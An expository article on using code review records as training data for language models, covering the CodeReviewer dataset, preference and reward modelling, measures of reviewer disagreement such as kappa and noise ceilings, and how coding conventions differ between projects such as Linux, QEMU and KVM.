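# Learning from code review when reviewers disagree and project conventions differ

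## Code review and how its comments become training data

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the project. Reviewers look for bugs, confusing names, missing tests and departures from the project's usual practices. Both open-source projects and companies review code this way and keep a record of the discussions, often in public. These records are useful to people who train language models to write or review code, because they contain millions of examples of a programmer looking at specific code and telling its author what to change. But two reviewers on the same project can want opposite changes, and advice that is right for one project can be wrong for another.

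### From submission to merge

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. A contributor who wants to change the code opens a pull request. *Pull requests*, a help page on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines this as a proposal to merge code changes into a project.

*Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a case from a Java project. In the contributor's change, a method for fetching recently finished jobs returned `null`, Java's marker for the absence of any object. The reviewer wrote, "I think we should return an empty list instead of null here." An empty list is safer because code that loops over it does nothing, while code that loops over `null` crashes.

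A contributor typically begins by editing the existing code, C0, into a new version, C1. The site shows the changes as a diff, which marks deleted lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. A run of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around it is a diff hunk. Automated tests run, and reviewers read the diff, attach inline comments to particular lines, and submit a verdict. The contributor then revises the code into C2, which completes one review round. After a few rounds, a maintainer, who has the authority to accept or reject changes, merges the pull request or turns it down.

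Code review platforms record verdicts differently. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three: approve, request changes, and comment without doing either. Anyone who can read a repository can review its pull requests, so a comment in the record may come from a maintainer or from someone outside the project. Gerrit's *Review Labels* describes a scale from −2 to +2. A change needs at least one +2 and no −2 to be merged. A −1 means that the reviewer would prefer something different but doesn't object if someone else accepts the code.

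The scores partly reflect the quality of the code and partly the reviewer's authority. Gerrit describes +2 as basically the same as +1, except that it comes from someone with final say over the project. Two reviewers with the same opinion of a change can therefore give it different scores because they hold different ranks. A model trained on these scores as measurements of code quality is also being trained on the project's hierarchy.

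### The CodeReviewer dataset

Li and colleagues built a widely used research dataset from this workflow, called CodeReviewer after the model they trained on it. They took the 10,000 most-starred GitHub projects in each of nine programming languages and kept those with at least 1,500 pull requests and a licence that allows redistribution. For general pre-training, they used only the 1,161 projects with more than 2,500 pull requests. These projects had about 7.9 million pull requests in total and supplied about 2.5 million code changes with a comment and 4.3 million without. The researchers also built three smaller datasets, one for each task they wanted a model to perform.

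| Task | Input | Target | Training examples | Validation and test, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation | diff hunk | whether it needs a comment | about 266,000 | about 31,000 |
| Comment generation | diff hunk | the reviewer's comment | about 118,000 | about 10,000 |
| Code refinement | C1 and the comment | C2 | about 150,000 | about 13,000 |

Several of the rules used to build the dataset affect how it represents disagreement. For comment generation, Li and colleagues kept only the earliest comment on each hunk, so a second reviewer's reply that the first was wrong is lost. For quality estimation, they labelled every commented change as suspect and every uncommented one as correct, so the label depends partly on how readily the reviewer objects. For refinement, they assumed that when the commented lines changed in a later commit, the comment had helped cause the change. This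 is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it cannot distinguish an author who was persuaded from one who gave in. They also split the data by project, with the busier projects in training and the rest in validation and testing, so the test measures performance on projects whose conventions the model was not trained on.

The records also omit most of the context of each review. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the fields of several review datasets and lists the repository and the pull request's number, title and description as absent from CodeReviewer. In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) could not trace the comment-generation set because it had kept no pull request identifiers. For the refinement set, they matched comment text against GitHub and recovered the reviewer's name and the time of posting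 for all but 618 of the 150,406 training examples. The repository can also be recovered for this set with some effort, but the standard way of training on the data ignores both reviewer and repository.

Quality is a separate problem. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues judged 48% of a sample of the comment-generation pairs unsuitable for teaching a model to write actionable comments from the diff alone (*Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, 2026).

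### Four ways to turn a comment into a training signal

The most direct use of a comment is as text to imitate. The model reads the hunk containing `return null`, and training raises the probability that it assigns to each successive word of the reviewer's sentence. Formally, with $c$ for the code change and $w_1, \dots, w_k$ for the words of the comment, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(w_t \mid c, w_{<t}).$$

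Every comment enters this sum on equal terms, as Lin and colleagues point out, whoever wrote it and however good it is. Imitation also treats one person's remark as the single right answer. The CodeReviewer model scored only 5.32 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the human comment, yet six programmers who rated its comments on 100 selected changes gave them 3.60 out of 5 for information and 3.20 for relevance. Some of that gap must come from acceptable comments that simply were not the one on record. (The model was tiny by present standards, so the absolute scores are of historical interest only.)

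A model can be trained to imitate the accepted code instead of the review comment. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started from 16.4 million pull requests and trained on about 2 million merged ones, with a cap of 2,000 per repository to keep the largest projects from dominating. Reviewers influence this training only through their effect on the final code.

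A review can also yield a preference. If the author replaced `null` with an empty list and the project merged the result, then C2 is presumably better than C1, and the two versions form a training pair. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) describes an early version of this method, in which a language model reads the code before and after a commit, explains the change, and states the criterion by which the later code is better. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) applied the method on a larger scale. They mined single-file commits from merged pull requests, used several language models to discard changes without one clear purpose, and sorted the rest under five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. Together with pairs from programming contests and pairs with artificially inserted bugs, these commits gave more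 than 350,000 preferences. The method doesn't use the review comment, so a pair records that the project accepted the change but not the reviewer's reason for it.

A review can also be reduced to a single number, a scalar reward. Guo and colleagues labelled a commit's review as positive if its comments had been resolved and the lines they referred to had changed, and as negative otherwise. They trained a scoring model on 174,661 positive and 114,458 negative examples and used it to evaluate machine-written reviews. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) reports experiments that used rewards to train a comment-writing model, based either on how close its comment was in meaning to the human one or on how much easier the comment made the revision for a second model. Such scores are easy to collect, but a comment that the author followed to merge quickly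 receives the same score as one that prevented a crash.

Finally, a comment can become a rule, or one item in a rubric that a grader uses to check new code. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), each item states one property that a correct change should have, with a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have) and a label for the aspect of the change it concerns. The reviewer's remark might become "returns an empty list when no jobs have finished", with weight 2. *Sphinx* (2026) applies a similar checklist to machine-written reviews and has to penalize length, because a longer review satisfies more items by chance. Neither work takes its items from human comments. A model writes the rubrics after exploring the repository, and the *Sphinx* checklists come from code diffs. Deriving items from reviewers' comments is a natural extension, and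 it could help with conflicting advice because a written rule can name the project it applies to.

### How a reward model steers training

Preferences need one more step before they can train anything, because a pair says which of two pieces of code is better and a model in training produces code that nobody has compared with anything. A reward model fills the gap. It is a model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, that takes a task and a candidate output and returns a single score $r$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

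$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \text{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers $a$. If $a$ scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the choices people made are as probable as possible under this formula.

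A preference model uses only the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the data cannot fix an absolute level. This is useful in code review if, for example, one reviewer scores every change a point lower than a colleague but ranks the changes in the same order. Pairs built from the two rankings are identical, so the difference in strictness cancels, whereas it would remain if the raw scores were used as rewards.

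The reward model then takes the place of the human judge. The model in training proposes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward models are imperfect, and a model trained too hard against one learns to exploit its mistakes, so developers add a penalty for straying from the starting point. The objective that Liu and colleagues give is to choose the policy $\pi$ (the trained model, seen as a set of probabilities over outputs $y$ for each task $x$) that maximizes

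$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. The exact solution makes $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. In other words, training multiplies the odds of writing $a$ over $b$ by $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a lead of half a point multiplies them by about 148. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a mild preference in the reward model can become a near-fixed habit in the model it trains.

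### The missing indices

Two repositories can have opposite conventions about how a function should end. Reviewers in repository A ask for early returns, where the function checks for special cases at the top and returns as soon as it finds one. Reviewers in repository B ask for a single exit point, with the result held in a variable and one `return` on the last line. Programmers defend both styles, and each comment is correct in the repository where it was written. When both kinds of comment enter one training set, a model trained to imitate them gets opposite advice for nearly identical hunks. If the comments are used to build preference pairs instead, the early-return version is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others.

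A reward written $r(x, y)$ has no way to represent this, unless the code in $x$ happens to give the repository away. It can assign only one difference to the two versions, and the proportions in which A and B supply comparisons will decide what that difference is. The notation has left something out. Each judgement came from some reviewer $j$ in some repository $k$, and the full form is

$$P_{jk}(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r_{jk}(x, a) - r_{jk}(x, b)\big).$$

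Dropping both indices gives a pooled reward, which is the same for everybody. Keeping only $k$ lets projects A and B differ but treats everyone within a project as interchangeable. Keeping only $j$ carries each person's taste from project to project. The reward model of Paul and colleagues is indexed differently, by a written instruction that names the scoring criterion. But readability is a single criterion for all repositories, and early returns can count as more readable in one and less readable in another.

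The central problem in learning from conflicting reviews is which of these indices to keep. Keeping both everywhere would be the most faithful choice with unlimited data, but the traceable part of CodeReviewer, after cleaning, has on average only about 270 training comments per repository and 13 per reviewer, spread over every subject a reviewer might comment on. A reward fitted to 13 comments would mostly reflect chance. Dropping an index gives each estimate more data but averages over people or projects whose standards may really differ.

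## How often reviewers disagree about the same change

Pooling all reviewers into one reward does little harm if they usually reach the same verdict on the same change. How often they agree is hard to measure because many changes have only one reviewer, and when there are several, later reviewers can normally see what earlier ones wrote.

### Opposing scores in OpenStack and Qt

The largest count comes from *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020), which covers 49,694 reviews in which more than one person took part. The reviews come from Nova and Neutron, two projects in the cloud-computing platform OpenStack, and from QtBase and Qt Creator, two projects in the Qt toolkit for building user interfaces. All four use Gerrit's scale, on which only core team members can give a +2 or a −2. The researchers counted a review as divergent if the same version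 of a change received at least one positive and one negative score. If a reviewer later changed a score, the researchers used the original.

| Project | Reviews | With opposing scores | Merged after +2, then −2 | Merged after −2, then +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova | 21,224 | 32% | 46% | 94% |
| Neutron | 9,936 | 37% | 58% | 92% |
| QtBase | 12,459 | 19% | 56% | 82% |
| Qt Creator | 6,075 | 15% | 43% | 75% |

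Policy probably explains part of the gap between the two communities. OpenStack normally requires two +2 scores and Qt only one, so an OpenStack change needs approval from more people, any of whom might object.

When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, projects eventually merged 71% of the changes on average. They merged changes much more often when the approval came after the block, although only 91 changes followed that pattern, four of them in Qt Creator. Hirao and colleagues suggest that a late supporter encourages the author to revise the change and get it merged. Rank may also play a part. Among the most active reviewers, they found a few senior members in managerial roles who seemed to join late to push through high-priority work. A model trained on merge decisions may therefore be learning partly from which reviewer voted last.

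In review 12807 in QtBase, one reviewer approved the change with a +2. Another then gave it a −2, arguing that it had to cover more before the project could accept it. They discussed its scope for five days but never agreed. A month later the author, who had stayed out of the discussion, abandoned the change. The author had made several earlier contributions to QtBase but never submitted another. This change would appear in a training set as rejected code, although the second reviewer objected to what it left out.

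The researchers read the discussion of every Nova and QtBase change that had received both a +2 and a −2. Of the changes that were abandoned, 54% in Nova and 61% in QtBase had run into what the paper calls external concerns, which lie outside the content of the change. Often someone had already fixed the problem elsewhere, or the change had to wait for a later release. Most of the remaining disputes concerned design. Senior OpenStack reviewers sometimes gave a "procedural −2" simply because a release was near, so the score was not a judgement of the code. In one case a reviewer blocked a change that a colleague had approved, waited until the release was out, and then withdrew the score.

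### When one reviewer raises what another missed

When one reviewer gives a change a +1 and another gives it a −1, they usually don't actually disagree. Hirao and colleagues read a random sample of 630 reviews with both scores and found no actual disagreement in 407 of them. In most of those 407, the reviewer who gave the −1 had noticed a problem that the other reviewer had not, and everyone then waited for the next version. Actual disagreement was far more common when the scores were +2 and −2. Of 131 abandoned changes with both of those scores, only five involved no actual disagreement.

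In Nova, 73% of the sampled +1/−1 reviews were false alarms. If the same rate held wherever a −1 was the strongest objection, and every −2 marked a real dispute, genuine contradictions would fall from 32% of Nova reviews to around 10%. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers did not sample reviews with both a +2 and a −1. The scores also miss some disagreements, because reviewers may argue without giving opposing scores, talk elsewhere, or object to different versions of the change. A reviewer who sees that someone has already objected may not add a score, which could explain why the positive score came before the negative one in 70% of divergent reviews.

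An experiment gives a clearer view because each reviewer works alone. *First Come First Served* (2022) had 106 participants, most of them software developers, review the same Java change, which contained two planted bugs in different files: an unhandled corner case and a missing `break` statement. Neither bug was found by 30 participants, while 26 found only the corner case, 24 found only the missing `break`, and 26 found both. Two participants picked at random had only about a 24% chance of having found the same set of bugs. Those who found one bug were hardly more likely than the rest to find the other, so the participants did not divide into careful and careless reviewers.

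Some of the variation came from the order of the files, which the experimenters randomized. When the file with the corner case came first, 61% of participants found the bug, compared with 36% when it came last. The difference for the missing `break` was smaller and could have been chance. Most participants said afterwards that the position of the bugs had not affected them.

Reviewers of real pull requests also miss or leave out many valid issues. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 200 pull requests from 50 popular repositories and extracted 391 issues from the original human reviews. Six language models proposed further comments, and at least two software engineers independently checked each one. This added 1,114 valid issues, so the original reviewers had mentioned only 26% of the final list. They may have seen some of the others and thought them too minor to raise. On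 the other hand, Zhang and colleagues chose pull requests with more than two inline comments, which had probably received more attention than most.

Training should treat a reviewer's silence differently from a contradiction between reviewers. If one reviewer asks for an empty list and another doesn't mention it, the comment can stay in the data as it is. But if one asks for early returns and another for a single exit point, no version of the code satisfies both. CodeReviewer treats silence as approval by counting uncommented changes as correct, and judging by *AACR-Bench*, many of those labels must be wrong.

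### Asking maintainers about changes already merged

Another way to measure disagreement is to show maintainers changes that their projects have already accepted. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in March 2026 to provide a human baseline for a study of machine-written code. It recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without being told whether a person or a model had written them, and accepted 68%.

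The maintainers rejected the other 32%, but they rated the 47 changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and put about 85% of them at 80% or higher. At least half of the rejected changes must therefore have been close to mergeable. A reviewer who is slightly stricter than the last one can reach the opposite verdict on code like that.

Several things besides reviewer inconsistency could have affected the 32%. METR had to recreate each project as it was when the issue was open, so the automated tests and style checks that maintainers normally rely on did not run, though METR did tell them that the changes had passed a set of tests. The issues were old, and a maintainer may have applied today's standards to code that met the standards of its time. A maintainer who remembered a change being merged would be inclined to accept it, which could have lowered the figure. The sample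 was also only 47 changes, so the 95% interval for the share accepted is roughly 54% to 80% from sampling error alone.

The study also can't show how often two maintainers agree, because only one reviewed each change. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, and METR divided the scikit-learn changes between its two. Their verdicts can be compared only with the projects' original decisions, which were to merge all 47 changes. METR did not include human changes that the projects had rejected, so the 68% acceptance rate doesn't show how closely the maintainers' verdicts are related to the original ones. The two would be unrelated if the maintainers had also accepted 68% of the rejected changes, and closely related if they had accepted none.

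### Agreement beyond chance

When two people do judge the same items, the simplest measure is the share on which they agree. This share can be high for uninteresting reasons. Two maintainers who each accept 90% of changes at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share to expect if each person kept the same overall acceptance rate but gave verdicts without regard to the other's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that maintainers A and B both review the same 100 changes:

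| | B accepts | B requests changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A requests changes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 70 of the 100 changes, so the observed agreement is $p_o = 0.70$. The agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$. Kappa is therefore $(p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e) = 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.20$, which is low.

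Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If A and B had each accepted half of the changes, the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.40. Kappa becomes misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) reports 96.6% agreement between two annotators on whether a bug report contained a summary, but a kappa close to zero, because nearly every report had one. It is best to give both the percentage agreement and kappa.

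In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) obtained a kappa of only 0.154 from two people who labelled the same 25 pull requests. Dautovi and Wu had required at least 0.61, a conventional threshold for substantial agreement, before treating the labels as reliable. The raters answered four questions about whether some piece of work in each pull request came with a matching check, such as a unit test for new logic or evidence that the result met a stated requirement. They could answer both, only the work, only the check, or not applicable. They did not decide whether to merge the pull requests. Kappa did not exceed 0.184 on any question.

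These low figures could come from an unclear labelling scheme or from inconsistent raters, and Dautovi and Wu say they cannot tell which. The result is weak evidence about how often maintainers disagree over merging, but it does show how disagreement this large can change a conclusion. Based on one rater's labels, the work in pull requests written by AI agents had a matching check 2 percentage points more often than the work in human ones, but based on the other's, it had one 10 points less often.

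Two other small studies used tasks closer to ordinary reviewing. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three expert developers to sort 60 machine-written review comments into those that identified a known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. Each pair of experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether 18 reported mismatches between programs and their written descriptions were genuine. All five agreed on only six. The average pair agreed 61% of the time, and a version of kappa for larger groups was 0.13. It seems normal for two competent people to differ on a quarter to a half of judgement calls like these.

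### Four sources of disagreement

Whether more data would help depends on why reviewers disagree. Suppose one reviewer approves the change in which a method returned `null` when no jobs had finished, and another objects.

| Source | What might have happened | What more reviewers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The approving reviewer overlooked code that loops over the result and would crash | Cancel it out, if people err independently |
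| Different information | The approving reviewer knows that other code relies on `null` to mean "not loaded yet" | Possibly outvote the person who knows |
| Different standard | The objector wants the safest behaviour, while the other wants no change in behaviour before a release | Show which standard is more common |
| Taste | The objector simply dislikes `null`, and the project has no position on it | Dilute it |

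Collecting more labels helps most when reviewers disagree because of mistakes, but it matters how the labels are combined. In the experiment with two planted bugs, about half of the participants found each one, so a majority vote would be close to a coin flip however many people took part. If one report is enough, five independent reviewers have about a 97% chance of catching the bug. A majority vote is useful when several people have considered a particular objection, but it is a poor way to combine lists of things that people happened to notice. Combining labels also does not cancel out mistakes with a common cause. For example, if everyone sees the files in the same order, everyone is more likely to miss what is in the last one.

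When reviewers disagree because they have different information, they need an explanation rather than another vote. In Qt review 8724, one reviewer gave a negative score because they believed the same fix was needed in other places. A colleague explained why it wasn't, and the reviewer withdrew the score. Ten more votes from people with the same false belief would have made the data worse. *CR-Bench-v2* has a similar case, in which a comment warned that some code in Django, a web framework, would fail on versions of Python before 2.7. The published label is "noise", but anyone who didn't know which versions Django supported at the time could reasonably have called the comment a valid suggestion.

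When reviewers apply different standards, collecting more labels only measures the mix of standards more precisely. Alebachew, Ko and Brown (2025), in *Are We on the Same Page?*, surveyed 289 people from 81 open-source projects and interviewed 23 of them. Maintainers put more weight on whether a change fits the project's goals, while contributors overestimated how much novelty counts. People also often mistook a difference in approach for bias against them. Reviewers in *Fidelity Probes* similarly disagreed about which behaviours of an old interface a new specification should keep. Averaging can't resolve such disagreements, or those between repositories with opposite conventions, because neither side has made an error.

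Taste does fade in an average, but only as the number of people grows. Suppose that $J$ reviewers each comment $m$ times on a recurring question, such as whether functions should return early. Let their tastes vary with variance $\sigma_t^2$, and let each comment also contain a one-off error with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the reviewers are independent, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Jm}.$$

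More comments per reviewer reduce only the variance due to errors. With three reviewers, a third of the variance due to taste remains however many comments each one writes. Review records tend to grow through more comments from the same few people.

Reviewers' written comments are worth keeping even when the training method needs only a score, because the source of the score, out of the four, can sometimes be identified from the comment but not from the score alone.

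### The noise ceiling

Disagreement also limits how well any model can do on a test that compares its verdicts with those of human reviewers. Consider a simple verdict, accept or request changes. For a given change, let $p$ be the fraction of qualified reviewers who would accept it, and suppose that the test uses the verdict of one of them, picked at random. A model that answers "accept" is right with probability $p$, and one that answers "request changes" is right with probability $1-p$. The best it can do is to give whichever verdict is more popular. Averaged over all changes, its accuracy can't exceed

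$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\, 1-p)\big].$$

This is the noise ceiling. Estimating $p$ for each change would take many reviewers, but two independent reviewers per change are enough to put bounds on $C$. The chance that they agree is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Let $A$ be the average of this over all changes, and let $d = |2p - 1|$ be the majority's margin, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Then

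$$\max(p,\, 1-p) = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1+d^2}{2}.$$

Because $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of $d^2$ and at most the square root of that average. Since the average of $d^2$ is $2A - 1$, it follows that

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling equals the upper bound when all changes are equally contentious, and the lower bound when reviewers are unanimous about some changes and evenly split on the rest.

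In the example with maintainers A and B, agreement was 70%, so the ceiling on accuracy lies between 70% and 82%. A model that accepts every change already scores 75%, so the ceiling must be at least that high. A model with 81% accuracy could therefore be close to the ceiling, while one with 75% may have learned nothing. Without an estimate of the ceiling, both scores would look respectable and fairly similar.

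The estimate needs two independent verdicts on the same change. The OpenStack and Qt scores don't qualify, because reviewers could see earlier scores, and METR's study has only one new verdict per change. The ceiling also depends on what the test counts as the right answer. If all changes are equally contentious and two reviewers agree 70% of the time, the best possible model matches a single reviewer 82% of the time and the majority of a three-person panel 91% of the time. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label of three experts on 71.7% of comments. That task had three possible labels, so the formula above doesn't apply directly. But 100% was not a realistic target, because the experts agreed with one another on only 48% to 75% of the comments.

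Disagreement among reviewers limits how accurately a model can predict their comments, but it doesn't limit how well the model can review code. In the planted-bug experiment, 52 of the 106 participants found the corner case, so a model asked to predict whether a randomly chosen participant had reported it could be right at most 51% of the time. But the bug was certainly there. If a test treated each participant's report as the truth, a model that always found the bug would be marked wrong about half the time.

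A model can predict verdicts more accurately when it has more information about how people reached them. In that experiment, a model given the file each participant saw first could predict "found" when the corner case came first and "missed" when it came last, and would be right 62% of the time. Identifying the reviewer or the project can also improve on a pooled model's predictions when disagreement comes from lasting differences in standards or taste, but identifying the reviewer does not help when it comes from one-off mistakes.

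## How coding conventions differ between and within projects

Reviewers from different projects may contradict each other only because their projects have different conventions, on anything from indentation to whether a bug fix needs a test. A model can take a convention into account only if it has access to information about it, and projects differ in how many of their conventions they write down.

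### Kinds of convention

The Linux kernel and QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers, are both large C projects. *Linux kernel coding style*, from the kernel's documentation, differs from QEMU's style rules on basic matters. The QEMU rules on braces and type names below come from an older edition of its guide, *CODING_STYLE*.

| | Linux kernel | QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation | Tabs, eight characters wide | Four spaces, with tabs only in Makefiles |
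| `if` with a single statement | No braces, unless another branch needs them | Always braces |
| Names of structured types | Lower case, mixed case discouraged | CamelCase |

A reviewer who asks for braces around a lone `return` is right in QEMU and usually wrong in Linux.

Conventions cover much more than layout. Some examples in the next table come from KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Its maintainers set out their rules in the kernel documentation's *KVM x86*.

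| Kind | Example | What usually enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Linux indents with tabs | A formatter or linter |
| Naming | QEMU writes type names in CamelCase | A linter for the case, a reviewer for the choice of words |
| Error handling | Linux functions do shared cleanup in one place | A document and reviewers |
| Tests | Most KVM bug fixes need a way to reproduce the bug | A document and reviewers |
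| Changelog | KVM changelogs start with what the patch changes | A document and reviewers |
| Architecture | Contributors should reuse an existing function | Mostly reviewers |

A linter is a program that checks code against rules without running it. It can flag a name in the wrong case but can't reliably detect a poorly chosen one. Tools also affect which conventions appear in review data. If a formatter fixes indentation before anyone reads the change, reviewers have no reason to mention it, even in a project that is strict about indentation. The number of comments on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how strict a project is about it.

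Architectural conventions are the hardest to learn without a reviewer. When a coding agent changed documentation in Phoenix, an open-source project, the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to the function `async_evaluate_dataframe` because it was the more common choice for batch work. The function was in a file that the pull request did not touch. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) took this example from 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. Of these comments, 6.5% named existing code outside the change, though the true share is probably higher because Farrag's method missed many references. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files.

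Conventions can also move from reviewers into documents. Some kernel maintainers want contributors to declare local variables in order of line length, longest first, which developers call reverse Christmas tree order:

```c
struct long_type_name *item;
unsigned int count;
int err;
```

Corbet (2018) reported in *Toward a kernel maintainer's guide* that a minority of maintainers enforced this order, and gave it as an example of the "local customs" that surprise newcomers. Networking code had the same convention, but the networking handbook did not mention it until a maintainer, Kicinski (2022), added a section. Before then, anyone who relied on the handbook could have mistaken a request to reorder the variables for one reviewer's taste. The Linux kernel documentation's *Subsystem and maintainer tree specific development process notes* asks maintainers to consider documenting requirements that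 contributors routinely overlook. The written rules may therefore overrepresent conventions that outsiders find surprising.

### Opposite rules inside the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is one repository, but the maintainers of each part first collect changes in their own copy, called a tree. The tip tree takes changes to the scheduler, timers and most code specific to x86 processors. KVM's x86 code has separate maintainers, and some of their rules differ from those in *The tip tree handbook*, which is part of the kernel documentation.

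| | Tip tree | KVM x86 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of a changelog | Context, problem, solution | What the patch changes, then context |
| Function comments in the kernel's standard documentation format | Yes, especially for globally visible functions | Almost never |
| Longest declaration first | Preferred | Preferred, but not strictly required |

The KVM maintainers acknowledge that their changelog order "directly conflicts with the tip tree's preferred approach". They argue that a contributor can usually state what changed in one sentence, and that people skimming old commits need this information. They concede that a description of the problem may matter more during the first review. For x86 code outside KVM, they ask contributors to use the tip tree's order.

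The tip tree's rules also conflict with the general kernel guide. The guide asks for one variable declaration per line, while the tip maintainers want variables of the same type declared together on one line to save screen space.

A reward model with a separate setting for each repository would still average over all these rules. It would also need a list of the files each change affects. In one case, a single file determines which rule applies. KVM patches must not use the subject prefix `x86/kvm`, which the project reserves for changes to how Linux runs as a guest inside a virtual machine, such as those in `arch/x86/kernel/kvm.c`.

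### How much outcomes depend on the repository

Style guides show that conventions differ but not how much the differences affect reviews. One way to approach this is to ask how much of the variation in what happens to pull requests lies between repositories, rather than among pull requests to the same repository. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

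Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between the typical values of different repositories, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within a repository.

Suppose repository A resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and repository B resolves three after 4, 8 and 16 hours. Taking logarithms keeps a few long waits from dominating the result. In base 2, the waits become 0, 1 and 2 for A, and 2, 3 and 4 for B.

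1. Within each repository, the values differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1. The variance is $(1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1$, so $\sigma^2 = 1$.
2. The two averages are 1 and 3, and their variance is 2.
3. Averages of three values would differ somewhat by chance even if the repositories were alike. This accounts for $\sigma^2/3 = 1/3$ of the variance, which leaves $\tau^2 = 2 - 1/3 = 5/3$.
4. The ICC is $(5/3)/(5/3 + 1) = 0.625$.

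About 63% of the variation in waits is therefore between repositories, which also means that the waits of two pull requests in the same repository have a correlation of about 0.63. The ICC can be high because repositories differ a lot or because pull requests within each one differ little, so a comparison of two groups should also report the between-repository variance, $\tau^2$.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) estimated the ICC for the time until a person or an automated rule merged or closed a pull request. It used 25,841 pull requests that coding agents had opened in 392 public repositories. The ICC was 0.39 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.52) after adjusting for the size and type of the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age. Excluding one unusual repository lowered it to 0.31.

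Russo then compared agents' pull requests with human ones in 280 repositories that had enough of both. The variance between repositories was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for humans, a ratio of 1.76. When waits run to several hours, a pull request in a repository one standard deviation slower than average typically takes about 2.8 times as long as usual if it comes from an agent and about 2.2 times if it comes from a human.

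| Outcome | ICC, agents | ICC, humans | Ratio of between-repository variances (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to resolution | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.76 (1.41 to 2.18) |
| Rejection | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.39 (1.71 to 3.47) |
| Changes requested | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.66 (1.11 to 2.28) |
| Review rounds | 0.39 | 0.31 | 1.16 (0.94 to 1.43) |
| Number of comments | 0.57 | 0.48 | 1.14 (0.95 to 1.34) |

The agents' ICC for waiting time is below 0.39 here because this comparison uses fewer adjustments and at most 200 agent pull requests per repository. The ICCs for rejection and changes requested are not comparable with the others because these yes-or-no outcomes need a different scale. For review rounds and comments, the intervals for the ratio include 1, so the repositories may not differ more for agents than for humans.

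Waiting time is only indirect evidence about conventions. A pull request may wait because the maintainers are busy, and a bot may close it for inactivity. Many agents' pull requests also get hardly any review. In the larger collection from which Russo drew the sample, 58% of their merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. The size of pull requests, which authors determine before review begins, also varied more between repositories for agents than for humans, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with reviewers. Requests for changes are more direct evidence, because a reviewer must have objected. But strict reviewers would request more changes than lenient ones, even if their repositories had the same conventions.

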